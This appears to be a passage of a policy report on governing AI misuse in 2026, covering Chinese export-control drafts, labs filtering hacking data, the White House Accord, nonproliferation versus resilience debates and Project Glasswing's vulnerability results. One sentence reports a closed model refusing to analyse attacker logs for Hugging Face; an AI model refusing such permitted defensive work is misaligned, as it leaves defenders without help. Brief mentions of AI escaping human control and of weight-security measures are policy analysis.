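China began to address its own exports on 16 October 2026, when its Commerce Ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI items and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The proposed bans include tools that use AI to generate and disguise malicious code, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the items that would need a licence.

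Large models would need a licence if they met any of the three tests described earlier, for training computation, number of weights or world ranking. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that no released Chinese model met the computation test, set at 10²⁶, in October. Four, including Kimi K3, met the size test, set at two trillion weights. A developer could easily avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The ranking test is the least predictable, since the draft names no ranking body.

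The provisions for open-source work make the draft much weaker. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. Developers who want to publish a controlled model would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would be granted almost as soon as they apply, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through apps and online services without a licence, but installing such a model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export.

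The American order restricted remote use of a closed model, whereas the Chinese draft would leave remote use alone and regulate the transfer of the model itself. This approach suits a government that wants to keep its companies' methods from foreign rivals while letting those companies sell services abroad. It does less to prevent misuse, because an attacker can use either a service or a published file. It is uncertain how easy publication would remain. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, said it was unclear what the fast clearance would mean in practice. Even if officials granted licences automatically at first, the requirement would let them start refusing later.

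The Chinese rules were evidently not final in early December. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls them a proposal. But one part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

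### Did the draft change what Chinese companies release?

Several Chinese developers became more cautious at about the same time. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly a week after the draft and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as often but did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

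Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights within days, which Tencent (2026) presents as part of a commitment to responsible openness. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company had filtered its training data to remove material on developing attacks, reverse-engineering programs and testing networks for weaknesses. Alibaba went furthest when it launched Qwen4-Max, a flagship with 2.4 trillion weights, on 16 November and kept the weights private, unlike those of earlier flagships. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills.

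The draft may have contributed to the changes. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg describe the changes as following it, and their article quotes Charles Li of TeamT5, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ministry told reporters on 16 October that it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. Those companies could have started to adapt months earlier.

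But the draft can't explain everything. Moonshot had to filter its training data before or during training, so it almost certainly decided to do so before the announcement. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. The companies had other reasons for caution. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

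Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret. Qwen4-Max is above the draft's size limit, but so is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November. The draft also promises automatic licences for open-source work. A commercial motive seems at least as likely, because Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max and would have to compete with other hosts if it gave the weights away. It still released Qwen4-35B-A3B under a permissive licence on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). That model has about 1.5% as many weights as Qwen4-Max. If the final rules make publication easy and Alibaba still keeps its best models closed, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

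DeepSeek, whose models have been popular with attackers, has also published conditions for future releases, including limits on when it will publish weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. All these measures are voluntary, and the companies can reverse them unless the final Chinese rules make some compulsory.

### The White House Accord

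American companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

With enough access, an outside auditor could still at least tell the board when a company's claims about its security are false. A public promise can also carry some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers about what they do. But no regulator has to approve the auditor or read its findings, and a company that dislikes the results can withdraw. Companies also rewrite their own rules when competition makes them harder to keep, as Anthropic did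 when it removed its commitment to pause, described earlier.

Even if every signatory complies, the accord's effect is limited because Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which produce most of the leading open-weight models, did not sign. Among the signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish some open-weight models, and better internal controls could stop a dangerous release. On present evidence, the voluntary changes at Moonshot and Tencent have done more than the accord to limit the hacking ability of open-weight models, because those companies publish the models in question.

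### Which rules have bound anyone?

A lawless world, as defined at the start, is one in which authorities can't identify the person responsible for a serious misuse, reach that person and prevent a repetition. Developers don't operate in such a world. The Commerce Department's letter quickly took two of the most capable models offline. According to ChinaTalk, China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, after reviews by two government bodies. American chip controls have kept Nvidia from selling its best products to willing Chinese buyers. In each case, the government could threaten a company that had something to lose.

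The newer AI laws have less of an enforcement record. Anthropic, OpenAI and others may comply with California's reporting rules without contesting them, which makes it hard to tell whether the law changes what they do. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI should provide a better test, but it is only weeks old.

Rules are much harder to enforce on weights that are already public. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order limited a service with a known operator, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them privately, which also kept their data from the company. In 2023, Meta used copyright notices to remove some copies of Llama, but others stayed in circulation. There is no well-known case of an authority making people give up their copies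 of a published frontier model.

Prosecutors can still use ordinary criminal law against someone who misuses a private copy of a model. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to produce sexual images of children. They did not need an AI statute or records from the model's developer. Investigators found him after Instagram reported images that he had sent to a teenager. He lived within the court's jurisdiction and had used Instagram, which kept records.

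Vapor Panda, the group behind some of the ARTEX attacks, is a harder case. CrowdStrike could identify the group, but an American or Greek court can't realistically have its members arrested, because Beijing may be protecting them, and nobody can delete their copy of DeepSeek's model. The group therefore passes the first part of the test and fails the other two. An anonymous criminal who runs a private copy abroad may fail all three. The practical ways to enforce rules against these users lie outside AI, through the banks that move their money, the networks that carry their attacks and the police in the countries where they live.

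## Slowing the spread or preparing for it

Since authorities can do little about private copies of a model, the policy debate is mostly about what to do before those copies exist. Advocates of nonproliferation want to keep the most dangerous models in a few secure hands. Advocates of resilience expect the models to spread anyway and want society to strengthen its defences before they do. Defenders of openness fear the companies and governments that would control access more than they fear the spread of the models.

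### Keeping dangerous models in few hands

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage, has a separate plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips to stop them from reaching the wrong buyers. Developers would secure the weights of any model that could help with a catastrophic attack and build in safeguards against misuse.

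Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready the tools for this kind of control are. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. Today, governments could limit open releases and developers could restrict a model to chosen users. Securing weights would take significant work. The tools that would still help after a leak are the furthest from ready. There are no working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous uses.

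Barnett and colleagues admit that such controls would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but think waiting would be worse. They hope to exempt home computers, which is realistic only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. If capable models have already spread, authorities may have to monitor consumer hardware too, and even that might not work.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, a milder form of control. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that for some future models only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes. China seems to be moving towards its own tiers. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) write that developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive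 ones would stay in the country.

Sharing weights with verified users is risky because a single careless recipient can make them public, as happened with Meta's Llama in 2023. If 200 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Developers can avoid this risk by giving verified users access through a service instead, but those users lose the independence that makes open weights attractive.

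### Bostrom's remedies

Keeping a technology from most people isn't enough if a single person can use it to devastate civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, preventive policing and stronger global governance. He doubts that the first two could be thorough enough by themselves. Preventive policing would stop individuals from causing such destruction, while global governance would stop states from harming each other or refusing to cooperate.

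To show what extremely effective policing might look like, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government might use the system. He says the case for such measures gets stronger as his hypothesis becomes more likely, but he doesn't say that the world should build the system.

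A government with these powers could also crush all opposition and stay in office permanently. If it were a world government, its opponents would have nowhere to flee. Suppose the system lowered the chance of devastation over a century from 10% to 5%, but raised the chance of a lasting global tyranny from 1% to 11%. It would be worth having only if the tyranny was less than half as bad as the devastation. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, which is a good reason to try less drastic measures first.

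### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society isn't ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she rejects the goal of indefinitely preventing such capabilities from spreading. She argues that a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few sites, because frontier AI always needs the largest data centres, whereas a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year.

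Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips today, and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. A government that inspects every site with at least 1,000 chips can control the capability for about two years. To control it for six and a half years, the government would have to inspect every site with at least eight chips. Toner compares this to a world in which atomic bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land becomes a suspect.

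Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer. Governments would help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, and software companies would build the best models' skills into common defensive tools before attackers had similar models. Officials would also plan how to restore services after a major attack. Toner says these are only sketches, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

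*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Its framework covers measures that discourage harmful use, block it or limit the damage. Moderate success at each stage can combine to reduce harm substantially. For example, if punishment deters a third of attacks, better security stops half of the rest, and backups halve the losses from those that succeed, total losses fall to a sixth of what they were.

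In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most defences should be outside the model. A model asked to write a polite email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan the message and block its link. They also warn that relying on a few guarded models creates single points of failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

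In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes what he calls defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders. These include secure software and systems for cleaning indoor air and detecting disease early. He prefers defences that don't put a central authority in charge. His approach would avoid much of the danger in Bostrom's remedies, but it requires defensive technology to arrive in time.

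### Openness as a check on power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks strict control of AI could create the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that if AI becomes as powerful as its critics fear, the few people with full access will gain enormous power over everyone else. He would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of restricting who may develop it.

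The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its best models for everyone, made this worry more concrete. Two days later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Nearly 150 companies eventually supported the July letter in favour of open-weight models, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that such models end a dependence that lets one government "switch off national capability overnight".

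This kind of independence still depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by banning public release, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS's October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the ministry's later draft export controls as a potential shift away from openness. A country can keep the models it has already downloaded, but they would become outdated if new ones stopped coming.

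Openness also does little to counter the power that comes from secret models. Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the July letter, in which he says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any American one. That government could give the model only to its army and security services, so it wouldn't matter whether other developers had published theirs. Publishing weights also doesn't give anyone the chips to run as many copies as a large company can. Openness is therefore a more convincing answer to dependence on foreign suppliers than to domination by whoever has the most computing power.

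### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing was a large test of whether defenders can use a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations that build or protect important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in the Firefox release two versions earlier.

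Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Security firms check many of the flaws before Anthropic reports them, but some maintainers ask for the unchecked results. Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gives the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
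|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If organisations then took 55 days to install half of the patches, as Verizon found for flaws already under attack, a typical repair would take about ten weeks, well within a four-month buffer. The problem is the number of flaws, because maintainers patched about 3.2 a day between May and November, and at that pace they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may not notice every patch.

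Anthropic tried to have willing maintainers do more of the checking themselves. Of 34 unchecked reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project's maintainer found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Among the flaws that security firms checked for Anthropic, 94% were real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

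VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the results a "staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and that patches have appeared for 629 flaws. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The public record therefore covers mainly the part of Glasswing that depended on overworked volunteers, and probably understates what Glasswing achieved.

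VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Most of them may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The British and American government tests show that Mythos was better at building attacks, which is a different skill. If other models were already nearly as good at finding flaws, Glasswing's head start was smaller than it appeared.

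### How much time the defenders had

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, so defenders had about 16 weeks from the start of Glasswing to prepare for a public model that partly matched Mythos Preview. They had longer to prepare for one that matched its most dangerous skill. By Anthropic's count in November, two days before Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them.

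Glasswing's twelve named founders were ten American technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation. None was a hospital, a power company or a foreign government, although the founders' products indirectly protect many such organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Organisations outside the project still had to deal with the resulting patches and new attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that these would probably overwhelm security teams, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

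In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. They get its findings but cannot use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This helps more defenders without giving attackers the same tool. But it doesn't help someone who needs to investigate a break-in immediately, and no list of approved defenders can include every future victim. Hugging Face turned to an open model in July after a closed one refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attackers, as Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) reports.

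Glasswing supports Toner's view that a buffer is useful, but it also shows that defenders need more than early access to a model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched with help from Mythos by late May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code. A weaker model can evidently do more good than a stronger one if enough people are available to act on its findings.

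### Harms that outrun adaptation

Biology is the hardest case for resilience. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments would take years to develop and distribute. If nothing slowed it, a disease that started with 100 cases and doubled every week would infect 6.7 billion people in 26 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down sooner, but a vaccine that arrives after a year would still be too late for many people.

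Preparation is still useful, but the most important defences have to be in place before an attack. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Good masks can protect people from an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. DNA screening could stop an attacker even if an AI model had already given them correct instructions, but it has to cover nearly all suppliers to be reliable.

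Restriction also makes more sense in biology than in hacking, because few defenders need a general-purpose model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The laboratory trial described earlier found that mid-2025 models gave novices no large benefit, so there may still be time to combine the two approaches. If later trials find a large benefit, the argument for withholding weights will be much stronger.

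### Whether control can stay limited

Toner, like Barnett and colleagues, expects controls on AI to be invasive if they come late, but they draw opposite conclusions. Barnett and colleagues want governments to act while they need to watch only a few data centres. Toner fears that a permanent ban on a fixed capability would force governments to watch ever smaller computers. Both are right if the controls are meant to last. Early limits are less intrusive at first, but cheaper training will eventually undermine them unless governments also restrict research or the supply of chips.

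Temporary controls avoid some of this if they do end. Officials deciding whether a capability is safe to release will get more blame for a disaster than for a delay, so they are likely to extend the controls. A fixed end date would help, with any extension requiring a new decision and fresh evidence. Howard's supporters could still object that even a temporary limit gives some companies an advantage, and Glasswing did give the largest American technology firms early access to an unusually capable model.

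Restrictions may also fail before they become oppressive. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access controls a capability or only makes people look for it elsewhere. The limits on Mythos Preview partly worked. Outsiders gained access on the first day, but the model's most dangerous skill did not become publicly available for at least several months.

### Where the positions are compatible

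Much of the dispute is about how long to restrict access. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years, as developers usually do now. She says many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want only a delay of a year or two, often because they are more worried about AI escaping human control. She does not think adaptation would work as well against that danger. Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments prepare a way to sharply cut the world's available computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

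There is also some agreement on which models to restrict. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights, and would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving leading American companies legal permission to cooperate on security in return for publishing capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Under either plan, most models could remain open. But Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

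Delay and preparation are also more useful together. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would patch about 580 open-source flaws in six months. Publishing a dangerous model six months later would let them patch another 580, as would doubling the daily rate without a delay. Doing both would bring the total to about 2,300. Anthropic's $35 million August fund for open-source security consists of credits for using AI, but maintainers also need paid time to check reports of flaws and write patches.
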